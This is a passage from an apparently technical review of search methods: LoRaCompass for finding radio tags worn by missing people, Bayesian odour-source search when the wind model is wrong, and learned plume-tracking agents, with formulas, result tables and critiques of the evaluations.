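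A common rule of thumb in radio engineering is that a signal weakens by 10n dB each time the distance grows tenfold, where n is about 2 in open country and usually higher among buildings. Suppose a tag produces a reading of −30 dBm at one metre. A reading of −90 dBm then means the tag is a kilometre away if n is 2, but only 100 metres away if n is 3.

The change from one reading to the next is not much more reliable. Moving from 1,000 to 900 metres from the tag strengthens the expected signal by only 0.9 dB if n is 2, or 1.4 dB if n is 3. Reflections and background noise can easily change a reading by more than that. The signal may drop sharply when a searcher walks behind a tall building, even if they are heading straight for the tag.

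A recurrent network trained on sequences of readings from one site can learn how the signal behaves around that site's buildings, much as the recurrent agent in the previous section memorised its training mazes. At a new site, it may misread a drop in signal and turn the wrong way. The wrong turn produces a sequence unlike any in training, which makes the next decision less reliable.

The trend is easier to detect over longer distances. From 1,500 to 500 metres from the tag, the expected signal rises by 9.5 dB if n is 2 and by 14.3 dB if n is 3. The size of the rise depends on the site, but in both cases the signal gets stronger towards the tag.

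### Turning the readings into a map

LoRaCompass arranges all the readings so far on a square, three-layer map centred on the searcher. The map is 21 grid points wide, or about two kilometres.

The first layer, the signal map, holds the average reading at each point the searcher has visited. The second holds the same averages minus the average at the searcher's current position. If the averages are −85 dBm at a point to the west, −90 where the searcher stands and −96 at a point to the east, the second layer holds +5, 0 and −6. If the tag were inside a building whose walls absorbed another 15 dB in every direction, the averages would drop to −100, −105 and −111, but the second layer would not change.

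Subtraction therefore removes any offset that is the same across the whole site. It does not correct for signals that fade faster at one site than at another, or for the shadow of a particular building. In those cases, the method depends on enough readings for the overall trend to stand out.

The third layer marks each point as visited or unvisited. After 40 moves, the searcher has readings from at most 41 of the map's 441 points, and the program has to fill the rest with a placeholder number. It also records −120 dBm whenever a broadcast fails to arrive. The visit marks let the network tell real readings from placeholders. *MAPLE-RF* (2026), a method for locating a radio transmitter on a partly explored map, includes a similar layer so that its network can distinguish open space from unexplored space. Robots that look for objects in houses often build semantic maps, which record what kind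 of object is where.

The layers do not record the order of the readings. This discards some evidence, but it also means that two searchers who have visited the same points and received the same readings have the same map, even if they took different routes. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the map, condenses the three layers into a list of numbers called the search feature. A second network turns this feature into a probability for each of the five actions.

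Another option would be to predict the missing readings. *Active Perception for Radio Map Reconstruction in Uncharted 3D Air-Ground Environments* (2026) trained a planner to choose where to take measurements, so that a neural network could fill in the rest of a radio map for an unfamiliar city. The average error was 0.054 with the learned planner and 0.069 with a standard optimisation method. With a kernel-based statistical model in place of the neural network, the error was about 0.52 with either planner, so the choice of predictor affected the error far more than the choice of planner. LoRaCompass does not depend on a predictor of this kind because it needs only the direction of the tag, not a complete map.

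### Training with three losses

He and colleagues train the policy in a simulator built from real readings. For each grid point around a tag, the simulator stores a histogram of the recorded signal strengths and draws a reading from it whenever the simulated searcher arrives. They call one tag position, together with the readings around it, a site. The network adjusts its parameters to minimise a sum of three terms:

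L = L_PG + 1.5 · L_PD + L_SL

The first term, L_PG, is the policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning. It makes actions that earned +1 more probable and actions that earned −1 less probable.

The second term, L_PD, addresses random fluctuation in the readings. A "teacher" copy of the agent trains in a version of the simulator without fluctuations, while the "student" receives the noisy readings. L_PD penalises the squared difference between their search features, so the student learns to extract from noisy readings roughly what it would have extracted from clean ones. It does not have to return to the same point several times to average out the noise. The clean readings are another form of privileged information, since nobody can turn off the noise in a real city.

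The third term, L_SL, uses ordinary supervised learning to speed up training. It rewards search features from which a simple linear formula can predict the right actions, given the true displacement from the tag. In He and colleagues' tests, the policy gradient alone produced a good searcher slowly, and adding this kind of supervision gave good performance in less time. Training on the supervision alone progressed quickly but produced a poor searcher.

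### Breaking out of loops

A searcher who always takes the step the network rates highest can get trapped. Suppose the network rates east slightly higher at one grid point and west slightly higher at the next. The searcher then walks back and forth between the two, a problem that He and colleagues call *path looping*. The loop tends to continue because revisiting the same points adds almost nothing to the map, so the network's ratings are unlikely to change much. Loops can also involve many points.

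To prevent this, LoRaCompass adds a bonus to the network's probability for each action a and then takes the action with the highest total. The bonus is

g(a) = β · (e^(αΔv) − 1) / (e^(αΔv) + 1) · (1/√n − 1/√(n + 1))

Here n is the number of visits to the point the action leads to, including the upcoming one, so n is 1 for an unvisited point. Δv is the signal strength expected at the tag minus the current reading. When the current reading is much weaker than the expected one, the fraction in the middle is close to 1 and the bonus has its full effect. As the reading approaches the expected value, the fraction falls to zero, so the network's output alone determines whether to stop. He and colleagues set β to 8 and α to 0.5.

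With these settings, the full bonus is 2.34 for an unvisited point, 1.04 for a point visited once and 0.62 for a point visited twice. The first two differ by 1.30, but the network's probabilities can differ by at most 1. Far from the tag, the searcher therefore never steps back onto a visited point if an unvisited neighbour is available, and the network's probabilities determine only which unvisited neighbour it moves to. Once the reading is within about 4 dB of the expected value, the probabilities can outweigh the bonus.

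The bonus takes its form from the *upper confidence bound*, a rule for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards. The rule adds a margin for uncertainty to each option's estimated value, and the margin shrinks as the option is tried more often. A result called Hoeffding's inequality supplies the margin. If independent readings at one point always fall within a range of R decibels, then the average of n readings differs from the true mean by more than

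R · √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

with a probability of at most δ, the confidence parameter. For a range of 50 dB and a δ of 0.05, the margin is 67.9 dB after one visit and 34.0 dB after four. The first figure is larger than the whole range, so it says nothing about the true mean. Even the second is more than twice the 14.3 dB trend across a kilometre in the earlier example. Reducing the margin below 10 dB would take 47 visits to a single point, each with a wait for the next broadcast.

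The formula He and colleagues use keeps δ between 0.78 and 1, which makes the margin smaller but permits the bound a failure rate of at least 78%. The inequality also concerns the average signal at one point, whereas the searcher needs the direction of the tag. The bonus is therefore a heuristic that rewards new ground, with no guarantee of how soon the searcher will find the tag. It also differs from infotaxis, a rule from odour-search research that calculates how much each move is expected to reduce uncertainty about the source's position.

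It works well as a heuristic. He and colleagues compared it with three alternatives. Always following the network led to loops and a low success rate. Taking an occasional random step, or drawing each action at random from the network's probabilities, broke some of the loops but made the searches longer. The success rate rose with β until β reached 8, and fell slightly when β exceeded 13.

A more practical weakness is that the formula needs the signal strength expected at the tag, which He and colleagues treat as a fixed constant. They can measure it with a tag in the open, but a missing person may be lying on the tag or sitting in a basement. If the reading beside the tag is 10 dB weaker than the constant, the bonus keeps 99% of its value and the searcher walks past the tag towards unvisited ground. If the constant is 10 dB too low, the bonus becomes negative wherever the reading is stronger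 than the constant. A negative bonus favours points the searcher has already visited, so the searcher may settle near a strong reading some distance from the tag.

### Results at four unseen sites

He and colleagues used recorded readings from five sites, each four by four kilometres. They trained on one site and tested on all five, with more than 20,000 simulated searches in total. Each search could last up to 500 moves and succeeded if it ended within 100 metres of the tag.

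The LoRaCompass paper compares its method with four others. A ranging method, which estimates the tag's position from the signal strength and heads there, succeeded in 2.7% of searches on average. The Nelder–Mead simplex method, which compares readings from a few points and moves away from the weakest, reached 25.3%. The Robbins–Monro rule, which uses momentum to smooth out noisy changes of direction, needs no training and did better still. The fourth was a recurrent policy trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives success rates for searches that started within two kilometres of the tag.

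| Site | Robbins–Monro rule | Recurrent policy | LoRaCompass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training site) | 50.2% | 68.3% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 47.7% | 38.5% | 91.0% |
| 3 | 43.9% | 36.6% | 97.4% |
| 4 | 55.0% | 37.5% | 94.6% |
| 5 | 43.6% | 36.8% | 91.8% |
| Reported mean | 47.9% | 37.3% | 94.0% |

The recurrent policy scores 18 points higher than the Robbins–Monro rule on the site where it trained, but lower on every other site, so a rescue team in a new district would do better with the simple rule. LoRaCompass has a generalisation gap of 5.6 points, compared with 31 for the recurrent policy. When He and colleagues trained on site 2 instead, LoRaCompass scored 98.1% there and averaged 93.6% elsewhere, while the recurrent policy fell from 65.4% to 32.9%.

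LoRaCompass leads the recurrent policy by 31 points on the training site and by 57 points on the unseen sites. More than half of its lead therefore exists where neither method faces a new context, and so does not come from better generalisation. This part probably reflects better handling of noise and loops. Giving the recurrent policy the same exploration bonus would help to show how much of the remaining difference is due to the map.

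Tests of the map support its design. Performance fell when He and colleagues removed the signal layer, the difference layer or the visit marks. The success rate rose with map size until the map extended ten points in each direction, then improved little. This fits the idea that the trend becomes reliable only over a large area.

LoRaCompass also tolerated mistakes by the searcher, with a success rate above 90% even when half of the moves were random. Three searchers who shared one signal map found the tag more than 98% of the time. Performance declined beyond two kilometres because many broadcasts did not arrive, and without a signal the search becomes little better than a random walk.

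He and colleagues also tried the system outdoors. A person on foot searched a four-by-four-kilometre residential area with housing blocks, shopping malls and overpasses, and a drone searched a university campus. The results were similar to those in the simulator, although the search on foot was slightly less efficient because streets and buildings limited where the person could go. In one search on foot, the system led the person close to the tag even though about a tenth of the broadcasts failed to arrive. These trials test the whole system, including the wait for each broadcast and the obstacles on the ground, but the success rates in the table come from the simulator.

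### How unfamiliar the test sites were

All five sites are in Antwerp. The readings were recorded as moving devices sent messages to fixed receivers, and they come from a public University of Antwerp collection, *Sigfox and LoRaWAN Datasets for Fingerprint Localization* (2019). The 2019 release contains 130,430 LoRa messages from the city and covers 72 receivers. According to *Analysing the Data-Driven Approach of Dynamically Estimating Positioning Accuracy* (2020), the survey covered about 53 square kilometres, and most of the messages came from a central area half that size.

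Five sites of 16 square kilometres add up to 80, more than the surveyed area, so they must overlap or extend into places with no readings. If they overlap, training and testing share some streets, with the tag in a different position. That is still a new context by He and colleagues' definition, because the signal crosses different obstacles, but it is a much smaller change than going from Antwerp to a mountain valley, where a ridge could block the tag's signal from most of the map.

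The survey's transmitters also moved while its receivers stayed in place, which is the reverse of a search, so the simulator has to treat a fixed receiver as the lost tag. A signal weakens by about the same amount in either direction along a path, but operators usually mount city receivers high up, with few obstacles around them. A tag in the pocket of someone sitting in a stairwell would probably have a shorter range and a more irregular signal. The outdoor trials are more informative on this point than any number of further simulated searches in Antwerp.

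The efficiency score that He and colleagues report is the length of the shortest route divided by the number of moves the search took, averaged only over successful searches. A method that failed whenever a search became difficult could therefore get a high score. Three searchers with LoRaCompass scored 0.3. At that score, a tag 20 moves away would take about 67 moves to find, or a little over an hour with one broadcast a minute. Visiting every grid point in a spiral out to the same distance would take almost 1,700 moves, or about 28 hours.

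Including failures would raise the average number of moves for a single searcher. If successful searches take 67 moves and the 6% that fail take all 500, the average rises to 93. A failed search of that length would also mean walking up to 50 kilometres over more than eight hours, which matters more to a missing person than the average does.

The simulated searches may be harder than real ones in one respect, because He and colleagues assume that the tag is equally likely to be anywhere. Fan and colleagues found that people with dementia often return to familiar places. On average, the people in their records went missing 33 metres from somewhere they regularly spent time, although about 3% went missing much farther away, up to 9.8 kilometres. A search that began at a familiar place would therefore often start well within two kilometres of the tag, the range in which LoRaCompass performs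 best.

### The method behind the recurrent baseline

The recurrent policy in the comparison is a reduced version of a method designed for new environments. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Naderi Soorki, Aghajari and colleagues (2023) flew a drone with a LoRa receiver over a plain and a narrow canyon in Iran to find a student carrying a transmitter. The drone stayed at a height of 300 metres and could move in four directions or hover. Its policy was a recurrent network that received recent signal strengths, signal-to-noise ratios and actions.

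The reward was the strength of the received signal. This measures success less accurately than progress towards the transmitter would, because a signal can get stronger while the drone moves away. But the drone can measure signal strength during a real search, so the program could continue to train the policy in flight, whereas LoRaCompass cannot calculate its reward without knowing where the tag is.

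The basic version learned in one environment. For new environments, Naderi Soorki and colleagues added meta-learning, in which a program uses experience from earlier tasks to learn a new one faster. One network summarised the records of successful searches over the plain. A second network combined this summary with recent readings from the canyon to choose the next move. During the search, the program updated the first network with data from the plain and the second with data from the canyon.

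In the canyon, the version with meta-learning reached the student after 50 time slots of two seconds each, and the basic version after 141. A pilot who knew the student's location needed 31. A simple rule that sampled the signal in four directions and followed the strongest had eventually succeeded over the plain, but it never settled above the student in the canyon. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one canyon and one hiding place, so it is weak evidence of how often the method would succeed elsewhere.

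He and colleagues compared LoRaCompass only with the basic version, which is reasonable for a zero-shot test because the full method keeps training during the search. But the fall from 68.3% to 37.3% then shows only what happens to a recurrent policy without the part designed to cope with new sites, so it is still unknown whether LoRaCompass would beat the full method. The full method would be at a disadvantage with dementia tags because it learns from readings that arrive every two seconds. With one broadcast a minute, 50 readings would take 50 minutes to collect.

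More recent work again combines memory with meta-learning. Khan, Raichur and colleagues (2026), in *Active Sensing with Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Emitter Localization from RF Observations*, trained agents to search a simulated factory hall full of metal surfaces for a device that interferes with satellite navigation. Their best agent without memory succeeded in 80.1% of searches, and adding a recurrent network raised this rate further. They also report that meta-learning helped in layouts the agent had not seen.

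Their receiver had four antennas, so they could compare several features of the signal. Measures of signal strength looked much the same across most of the hall. Phase differences between the antennas, which depend on the direction the waves come from, varied more clearly from place to place and produced the best agent. A searcher with several antennas might therefore do better with phase differences than with signal strength, though reflections can make a signal appear to come from the wrong direction. The agents also received the signal features recorded at the goal as input. A search party would not have these for an unknown location, and they reveal considerably more than the single expected reading that LoRaCompass requires.

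## Searching for an odour source with a wrong model of the wind

LoRaCompass directs a search without modelling how radio signals spread through a district. In research on odour search, by contrast, the searcher often has a model of how the wind carries the odour. It uses this model as its observation function to maintain a belief about where the source is. A planner can then compute a near-optimal search, but only for the wind in the model. Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the real wind differs from the model in *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows*.

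### Rare detections and a model of the plume

In still air, an odour gets steadily stronger towards its source, so a searcher can follow the increase. Turbulent wind breaks the odour into patches with clean air between them. A searcher tens of metres from the source may smell nothing for tens of seconds, and a single whiff is a poor guide to the source's direction.

Heinonen and colleagues place the searcher on a grid of 81 by 41 points. The source is stationary, and the state is the searcher's displacement from it. At each step the searcher moves to one of four neighbouring points, where it finds the source, detects the odour or detects nothing. The goal is to reach the source in as few steps as possible.

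The detection probabilities come from the advection–diffusion equation for the odour's concentration θ:

∂θ/∂t + V ∂θ/∂x = D∇²θ + Sδ(r) − θ/τ

The wind carries the odour in the x direction at speed V, turbulence spreads it with diffusivity D, the source emits it at rate S, and it fades over a time τ. Once the plume is steady, the expected number of detections in one step is

h = (aSΔt / r) · exp(Vx/2D − r/λ), where λ = √(Dτ / (1 + V²τ/4D)).

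Here r is the searcher's distance from the source, x is how far downwind of the source it is, a is its size and Δt is the duration of a step. The chance of at least one detection is 1 − e^(−h). With the settings from Heinonen and colleagues' robustness test, this chance is 20% at ten steps directly downwind, 3% at 45 steps directly downwind, and about 1 in 47,000 at five steps upwind.

The belief assigns a probability to each possible source position, and the searcher updates it by Bayes' rule after each reading. The hidden context is the wind, described by V and D. The searcher uses fixed values of V and D throughout rather than estimating them.

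Most readings detect no odour, so how the searcher responds to these blanks matters a great deal. Loisy and Heinonen (2023), in *Deep reinforcement learning for the olfactory search POMDP*, compared solvers on a grid of the same size. With the best policy they found, searches averaged 63 steps and six detections. With a much weaker source, the averages were 217 steps and 1.6 detections.

### Infotaxis, space-aware infotaxis and Perseus

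An exact solution is infeasible to compute. Loisy and Eloy (2021), in *Searching for a source without gradients*, point out that a 100-step search with four moves and three possible observations per step has 12¹⁰⁰ possible histories, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

*Infotaxis*, which Vergassola, Villermaux and Shraiman proposed in 2007, avoids the problem by looking only one step ahead. It measures the uncertainty in the belief by its entropy,

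H(b) = −Σ b(s) log₂ b(s),

which is 1 bit for two equally likely positions and 4 bits for sixteen. For each possible move, the searcher calculates the average entropy it would have after the next reading, and it takes the move with the lowest result. Suppose the source is equally likely to be near or far, and the chance of a detection is 0.3 if it is near and 0.02 if it is far. A detection would leave 0.34 bits of uncertainty and a blank 0.98. Weighted by how likely each is, the average is 0.88, so the reading is worth about 0.12 bits.

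Infotaxis usually leads to the source because detections, and therefore information, come faster near it. But it tends to keep gathering information when it would do better to head for the likeliest place. Loisy and Eloy's *space-aware infotaxis* corrects this by also counting distance. In the version that Heinonen and colleagues used, the searcher minimises the expected value of

log₂(mean distance to the source + 2^(H−1) + ½).

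If the belief is spread evenly over 16 positions, H is 4 and the middle term is 8, the number of positions the searcher would check on average before finding the right one. So the sum is a rough estimate of the time left.

*Perseus* plans many steps ahead. It represents each plan by a list of numbers α(s), one for each state, giving the plan's value if that state is the true one. The value of a belief is that of the best plan on average:

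V(b) = max over α of Σₛ α(s) b(s)

For example, suppose searching the neighbourhood is worth 0.8 if the source is near and 0.2 if it is far, while moving on is worth 0.2 if the source is near and 0.4 if it is far. Searching the neighbourhood is then the better plan whenever the probability of "near" is above 25%. Perseus starts with a sample of beliefs, and Heinonen and colleagues collected 45,000 of them by running infotaxis. It repeatedly improves the plans for these beliefs by working backwards from the value of the beliefs that could follow. SARSOP, a related solver, chooses its beliefs as it runs and concentrates on those that good actions can reach from the initial belief.

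### How a wrong detection rate corrupts the belief

Suppose the searcher expects a detection rate of 0.3 per step near the source and 0.02 far away, but the true rate near the source is only 0.1. After ten blanks, its model favours "far" by

(0.98 / 0.7)¹⁰ ≈ 29 to 1.

The correct ratio is (0.98 / 0.9)¹⁰, or about 2.3 to 1. If both possibilities were equally likely at first, the searcher now gives "near" a probability of 3% when it should be 30%. Choosing between the two plans above, it moves on, although searching the neighbourhood is still the better choice.

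More evidence does not correct the error. In 100 steps near the source, the searcher will get about ten detections and 90 blanks. Under the wrong model, each detection favours "near" by 15 to 1, but the 90 blanks shift the overall odds to about 25 to 1 in favour of "far". With the correct rate, the same readings favour "near" by about 4,600 to 1. In the long run, a searcher near the source who uses the wrong model will conclude that it is far away whenever the true detection rate there is below 11%.

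The error also affects where the searcher goes to collect evidence. Infotaxis calculated an expected information gain of 0.12 bits for the reading, but with the true rate the expected gain is only 0.02 bits.

Duque Rodríguez, Gómez-Ullate and Mejía-Monasterio (2014), in *Limits on the performance of Infotaxis under inaccurate modelling of the environment*, found the same kind of failure in simulated searches. Infotaxis worked only if the assumed emission rate was between 0.5 and 2.5 times the true one. If the assumed rate was too high, the scarcity of detections led the searcher to place the source far away. Its belief often settled in a corner of the search area, moved to another corner when the searcher got close, and kept shifting until time ran out. If the assumed rate was too low, the searcher placed the source close by and wandered around the wrong spot while its belief converged on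 a false position.

Overestimating λ, which describes how far the odour travels before it fades, did little harm, but underestimating it sharply reduced the success rate. The emission rate may be the bigger practical problem. Engineers can measure wind and diffusivity with instruments, but the emission rate of an unknown source, such as a diseased plant in a field, is much harder to measure in advance.

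### Results in a more and a less turbulent wind

Heinonen and colleagues tested whether a wrong model does more harm when the searcher plans further ahead. They computed a Perseus policy for one wind and ran it in two others, while the searcher kept using the original model. One of these winds was more turbulent, with D doubled and V halved, and the other was less turbulent, with D halved and V doubled.

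Each search began 45 steps downwind of the source and four to the side, so the shortest route took 49 steps. The table shows the average number of steps beyond that minimum and the share of searches that failed to find the source within 10,000 steps.

| Strategy | Correct model | More turbulent | Less turbulent | Failures, more turbulent | Failures, less turbulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perseus | 39.1 | 349.1 | 91.2 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
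| Space-aware infotaxis | 43.8 | 179.4 | 79.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Infotaxis | 75.5 | 174.5 | 120.1 | 0.01% | 0% |
| Thompson sampling | 77.0 | 262.1 | 105.2 | 0% | 0% |
| QMDP | 97.9 | 1,852.1 | 231.4 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Thompson sampling draws a source position at random from the belief, moves towards it for ten steps, then draws again. QMDP chooses each move as if the source's position were about to become known, so it never moves just to gather information.

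Perseus performs best when its model of the wind is correct, but it takes twice as many excess steps as infotaxis when the wind is more turbulent than expected. These averages leave out failed searches. If each failure counted as 10,000 steps, Perseus's average would rise from 349 to about 600, while that of infotaxis would hardly change. In the less turbulent wind, Perseus comes second, behind space-aware infotaxis.

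The formula for h may explain why the direction of the error matters so much. The next table gives h for the three winds, assuming the odour's lifetime τ stays the same.

| Searcher's position relative to the source | Chance of detection in the model | More turbulent wind | Less turbulent wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 steps downwind | 3.0% | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| 45 steps downwind, 10 to the side | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.05% |
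| 5 steps upwind | 0.002% | 3.6% | practically 0% |

In the more turbulent wind, some odour drifts upwind, where the model makes detections almost impossible. If the searcher passes the source and detects the odour five steps upwind of it, the model favours a source 45 steps away over the true one by about 1,400 to 1, whereas the correct model would favour the true position by 2 to 1. A single such detection can therefore reduce the probability assigned to the true position to almost zero. In the less turbulent wind, the searcher mostly gets blanks where the model predicts an occasional detection, and a blank is weak evidence when detections are rare. Heinonen and colleagues noticed that failed searches often seemed to involve a detection where the model gave it a very low probability.

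They suggest that if the wind is unknown, it may be safer to compute the policy for a more turbulent wind than expected. They base this on the case where the real wind was less turbulent than the one used to compute the policy. Perseus took 91.2 excess steps in that case, compared with 349.1 when the real wind was more turbulent. The advice resembles a simple form of worst-case planning, and it fits the earlier finding that overestimating λ is safer than underestimating it.

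The experiment did not test a policy computed for the turbulent wind, so we cannot tell how much of the rise from 39 to 349 steps comes from the wrong model. More turbulence would probably make the search harder even with a correct model, because the wind gives less indication of direction. The change in ranking is better evidence of the wrong model's effect, since every strategy faced the same wind with the same wrong observation function. Perseus took 8.9 times as many excess steps as before, space-aware infotaxis 4.1 times and infotaxis 2.3 times. QMDP's excess time grew 19-fold, however, so strategies can be fragile for reasons other than looking far ahead.

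In *Optimal trajectories for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows*, Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2024) found that when a searcher smells nothing in a strong wind, a near-optimal policy is to zigzag slowly upwind and then, after a certain time, return to the starting area. By then the searcher has covered the most likely source positions upwind, and those it skipped near the start have become just as likely. The searcher returns earlier in weaker winds, so a policy computed for a stronger wind than the real one will probably turn back too late. Infotaxis almost never makes this return, so this error would rarely affect it.

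### When the detection map is right but the readings are correlated

A searcher's model can be wrong even if it gives the correct chance of detection at every point. All these strategies apply Bayes' rule as if readings were independent given the source's position. Real odour travels in puffs and filaments, so one detection makes another more likely. If the correct chance of detection is 0.1 near the source and 0.02 far from it, each detection favours "near" by 5 to 1. When a single puff causes three detections in a row, the searcher multiplies the three ratios and gets 125 to 1, although the three detections together may be little more evidence than one.

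Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bayesian olfactory search in realistic turbulent flows*, measured the effect of this error. They simulated turbulence by solving the equations of fluid flow and tracked millions of particles from a source, with no mean wind and with four strengths of mean wind. From the simulation they built an accurate map of detection probabilities, used SARSOP to compute near-optimal policies from that map, then ran searches in the simulated flow. For comparison, they used space-aware infotaxis, tuning its balance between distance and information for each task.

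In strong mean wind, the SARSOP policies generally still outperformed even the best-tuned version of space-aware infotaxis. Without mean wind, Heinonen and colleagues varied how fast the odour pattern changed between steps, and the tuned heuristic outperformed the SARSOP policies at all five settings with correlated readings. In three of those settings, the best version of the heuristic was plain infotaxis. Loisy and Eloy had found that space-aware infotaxis did better than infotaxis when there was no wind, but the detections in their simulations were independent.

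Mean wind helps by sweeping old patches away, so that successive readings have less in common. The 2025 study derives an upper bound on the time a stationary searcher needs to learn what its readings can reveal about the source. If ρ is the correlation between consecutive readings and is positive, the bound is proportional to

(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ).

A correlation of 0.5 triples it, and a correlation of 0.9 multiplies it by 19. In strong wind, however, correlation can help the searcher. The plume holds together as a beam, so the next detection tends to come near the centre line, which leads to the source. Some searches in strong wind were faster on average with correlated readings than with independent ones.

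Modelling the correlations better helped only modestly. When Heinonen and colleagues gave SARSOP the probability of each reading given the previous one, search times typically fell by 5–15%, not enough to match the heuristic in the windless case. Taking several readings per move worsened performance, because the searcher could become confident in a wrong source position early and get stuck where detections were extremely rare.

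Groups of searchers can reduce the damage from a wrong wind model if their members behave differently. In *Policy heterogeneity improves collective olfactory search in 3-D turbulence*, Piro, Heinonen and colleagues (2025) simulated groups that pooled their readings into one shared belief. Either every member used space-aware infotaxis, or some used infotaxis while the rest headed greedily for the likely source. With the best mix, five searchers were as fast as ten in a uniform group. Without mean wind, uniform groups of any size got lost in about 14% of searches, while mixed groups of ten almost never did.

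The members of a uniform group tend to stay close together and smell the same puff, so they count it several times in their shared belief. Mixed groups spread out. When Piro and colleagues replaced the simulated odour with independent detections drawn from the group's own model, the advantage of mixing shrank and tended to disappear in larger groups. Most of the benefit of mixing therefore seems to come from limiting the effect of the wrong model.

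When the source moves, the searcher's model of that motion can also be wrong. In *Olfactory pursuit* (Carbone, Piro and colleagues, 2026), the searcher had only approximate models of the odour and the source's motion. A blend of infotaxis and greedy pursuit was about 25% faster than infotaxis alone when the source changed direction fairly often. When the source moved in a straight line for a long time, both strategies did little better than a random walk, because the searcher's model underestimated how long the source would hold its course. The blend makes a wrong model less harmful, but the searcher never learns a better one, which Carbone and colleagues leave to future work.

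### Combining many wrong models

A searcher that is unsure of the wind could keep several models and compare how well each fits the readings. In *Many wrong models approach to localize an odor source in turbulence* (2025), Piro, Heinonen and colleagues develop such a method for a network of fixed sensors. They assume that the wind direction is known but the emission rate and λ are not. Combining ten values of each gives 100 models. None is correct, because the simple plume formula cannot match the simulated turbulence both near the source and far downwind.

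For each model, every sensor i computes its own belief bᵢ from its own readings. The method scores the model by how well the sensors agree:

Z = Σ over positions r of b₁(r) · b₂(r) · … · bₙ(r)

Suppose there are two sensors and three possible positions. Under one model, the sensors' beliefs are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), so Z is 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.43. Under another, they are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), so Z is 0.08 + 0.01 + 0.08 = 0.17. Dividing each Z by their sum gives the models weights of 0.72 and 0.28.

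Within each model, the product of the sensors' beliefs, rescaled, is the model's overall belief Bⱼ. The method raises each Bⱼ to the power of its weight wⱼ and multiplies the results:

B(r) ∝ B₁(r)^w₁ · B₂(r)^w₂ · …

In the example, the combined belief gives the three positions probabilities of about 73%, 21% and 6%.

Piro and colleagues compared this with sequential Monte Carlo, a standard method that estimates the source's position and the model's parameters together from a changing set of random guesses. In simulated turbulence, the standard method often assigned very high confidence to a wrong position. Correlated readings led it to overestimate both parameters, sometimes up to the highest values allowed. With the combined models, a narrow belief usually meant the estimate was close to the source, so an operator could tell when to stop. This link between narrow beliefs and accurate estimates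 almost disappeared when they used only the highest-scoring model, so the benefit comes from combining models and not just from ranking them.

They mention moving searchers as a possible extension. In the near-and-far example, suppose the searcher initially considers detection rates of 0.3 and 0.1 near the source equally likely. Ten blanks then favour "far" by 4.3 to 1 instead of 29 to 1, and the 100 readings that misled it before now favour "near" by about 2,300 to 1. The searcher is doing ordinary context inference, with a belief over pairs of source position and wind.

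However, the scoring rule does not work for a lone searcher, because with one sensor Z is the sum of a single belief, which is 1 for every model. The searcher could instead score each model by the probability it gives to the whole sequence of readings, a quantity closely related to Z. But correlated readings distort that probability too, and a searcher that has taken 90 readings has far less data than 16 sensors that have each taken 600.

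A moving searcher also uses its belief to decide where to take the next reading. If all its models wrongly exclude an area, it may never go there and collect the evidence against them. Fixed sensors record in the same places whatever the current belief.

The amount of computation needed for planning depends on the strategy. Infotaxis would need to update 100 beliefs instead of one and average their predictions, which is slower but straightforward. Perseus or SARSOP would have to plan over pairs of displacement and model. The 81-by-41 grid has about 13,000 possible displacements, so 100 models would give 1.3 million states, whereas Carbone and colleagues put the practical range for such solvers at around 10,000 states. It seems more natural to try the method with a group of searchers, since they could compare their separate beliefs as the fixed sensors do. Their readings would have to come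 from different puffs, which is easier if they do not all follow the same strategy.

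## Learned odour and gas searchers in new winds and buildings

The planners in the previous section need a model of the wind before the search begins. A program can instead learn by trial and error how to respond to odour and wind, without being given an explicit model of either. Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2021) trained simulated agents this way in *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes*. The agents fly about as fast as a fruit fly and can sense the wind, which changes direction while they search. The hidden context is how often and how far the wind turns, and how much odour the source releases.

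### Training agents to follow a plume

The agent receives three numbers 25 times a second. One is the odour concentration at its position, and the other two describe the wind it feels, relative to the direction it is facing. It has no map, no compass and no record of its position. It chooses how sharply to turn and how fast to fly. A recurrent network with 64 units connects the readings over time:

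h_t = tanh(W_h h_{t−1} + W_x x_t + b)

Here x_t holds the three readings and h_t holds the activity of the 64 units. Training determines W_h, W_x and b. The term h_{t−1} carries information from earlier readings, so the agent has a memory policy.

The simulated source releases puffs of odour that grow and thin as they drift with the wind at 0.5 metres per second. The agent earns 100 points for coming within 20 centimetres of the source and a little for every step that brings it closer. It loses a little for each step, and 10 points if it strays more than two metres from the plume. The program needs privileged information, the true positions of the source and the plume, to calculate these rewards.

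Singh and colleagues first trained each agent for a million steps in wind from a constant direction, then for four million steps in wind that turned by up to 60° about every three seconds. Each episode began at a random place and heading, and the program removed up to 70% of the puffs. They then tested each agent on 240 searches of up to 12 seconds in each of four conditions.

| Test | Wind direction | Puffs released | Relation to training |
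|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Never changes | All | Same as the first stage |
| Switch once | One turn of 45° | All | Familiar size of turn, but only one |
| Switch many | Turns about every 3 seconds | All | Same as the second stage |
| Sparse | Never changes | 40% | Within the training range of 30–100% |

The paper charts the number of successful searches but gives no percentages. The recurrent agents did better in all four conditions than agents without recurrence, which received a fixed window of the last 2 to 12 readings. The lead was largest when the wind switched. For the agents without recurrence, a longer window helped significantly in switching wind but not in constant wind.

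These tests differ little from training. Training used the stretch from 60 to 100 seconds of precomputed plumes, and the constant and switch-many tests began at 60 or 61 seconds, apparently in the same plumes. Singh and colleagues also trained 14 networks of each type and analysed the five with the most successes in the tests, so a typical training run would produce a worse agent. The journal version, *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes* (Singh, van Breugel and colleagues, 2023), includes a better test of generalisation. They halved the rate at which the puffs spread, which training had never varied, and report that the agents still performed well.

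The same caution applies to more recent success rates. In *Grow-Prune-Freeze Networks*, France and Daescu (2026) trained a plume tracker whose network adds layers as it learns. The tracker found the source in 98% of searches and in 94% of held-out trials. The held-out trials had new random starting conditions, so the small drop is not evidence of how the tracker would cope with a different kind of wind.

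### What the recurrent network remembers

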